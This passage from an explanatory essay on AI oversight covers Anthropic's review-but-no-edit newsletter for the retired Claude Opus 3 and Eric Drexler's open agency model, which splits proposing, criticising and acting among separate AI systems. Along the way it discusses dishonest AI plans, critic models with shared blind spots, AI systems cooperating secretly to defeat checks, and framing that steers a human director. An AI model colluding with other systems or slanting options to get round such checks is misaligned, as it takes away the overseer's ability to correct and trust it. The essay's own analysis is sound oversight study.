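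The second attempt, a newsletter called Claude's Corner, has clearer rules. Anthropic retired an older model, Claude Opus 3, in January 2026 after interviewing it about its preferences. The model had expressed interest in continuing to share its reflections, so in February the company started the newsletter for it, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Anthropic said its staff would review each essay before posting it but would not edit it, and would veto one only for a strong reason. It also said that the model did not speak for the company and that the company did not necessarily endorse the essays.

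The newsletter has an approval stage, because a person at Anthropic must post each essay before it appears. It lacks full sign-off, because nobody states that the claims are correct. Readers of the newsletter can be much more confident than readers of the blog that the model wrote the words. But Anthropic decides what goes into the model's prompts, and readers see only the essays that staff did not veto. An archive of the prompts and any vetoed essays would show how much those decisions shaped the newsletter.

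In both projects, Anthropic's staff could stop an article, and on the blog they also changed the text, so neither project is evidence that a model can manage a publication by itself.

### Separate systems to propose, criticise and act

The behaviour documents are meant to make one model trustworthy enough to plan a task, carry it out and report on it. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for early work on nanotechnology, suggests dividing these jobs instead. In his open agency model, AI systems do most of the work, but no single system controls a whole project.

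For the shelter's application, the process might go like this:

1. Several AI systems each propose a plan. One might build the application around the kitchen's failed safety inspection, another around the number of meals served.
2. Other systems criticise the plans. One checks the figures against the accounts, and another looks for conflicts with the foundation's rules.
3. The director reads the plans and criticisms, then chooses one, combines two or asks for more.
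4. A separate system writes and submits the application, with a limited task, budget and time.
5. People and other systems compare the result with the chosen plan, and use what they learn in the next round.

Large organisations already work somewhat like this. Architects submit designs, engineers check them for faults, a client chooses one and a builder builds it. The arrangement does not require every participant to be trustworthy, because a dishonest plan does nothing until someone chooses it, and the systems that criticise it gain nothing by protecting it. The system that submits the application also has no authority to change the charity's aims.

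These protections depend on the systems failing in different ways. If three critics each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, only 2.7% of errors will get past all three. If the critics are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the full 30% may get through. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output is another reason not to let a model judge plans it wrote. Drexler proposes using systems with different training and different tasks, and giving them few opportunities to cooperate secretly.

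Some useful work may not divide neatly into proposing and acting. People often find out what they want to say by writing it, and a programmer learns what is wrong with a plan by trying to carry it out. In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen made the related argument that AI systems that act will outperform systems that only advise, because they can choose their own experiments and learn from the results. If so, companies that insisted on separating proposals from actions would lose business to those that did not.

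Defenders of the model can reply that it does not require a complete plan at the start. The system can report what it has learned as it works, and the director can choose again. People also seem to judge whole plans more carefully than individual steps, as users of Claude Code did. This answers only part of the objection, because not all work has natural stopping points, as a grant application does. An agent defending a computer network against an attack may have to act before anyone can compare three proposals.

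The model also gives the director more to read. Five full applications at ten minutes each would take 50 minutes, more than many directors would spend on a single application. Five one-paragraph outlines would take a few minutes and still show the main differences. The director would then read one finished application closely, including the figures.

Another objection is that whoever frames the options steers the choice, much as slanted suggestions steer a writer. A director who is free to choose among five plans can still choose a poor one if all five leave out the best idea. The order of the plans and the wording of the criticisms may also affect the choice. If the same company supplies both the systems that propose plans and the systems that criticise them, it could influence the result without making the decision.

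Drexler's emphasis on diverse and competing proposals partly addresses this problem, because a slant in one system's plan should be easier to notice when compared with plans from other systems. The director can also ask a critic to list what all the plans omit, or reject all of them. Human advisers frame options too, and an organisation can question an AI system many times with different wording, which few advisers would tolerate. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so five systems may agree on a conventional plan for reasons that have little to do with the shelter.

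An easy precaution is for the director to write down what the grant is for before reading any proposals, much as the ACLU wants police officers to give their own account before they see the recording. A director who has written that guests have had no hot food since October will notice if none of the five plans mentions it.
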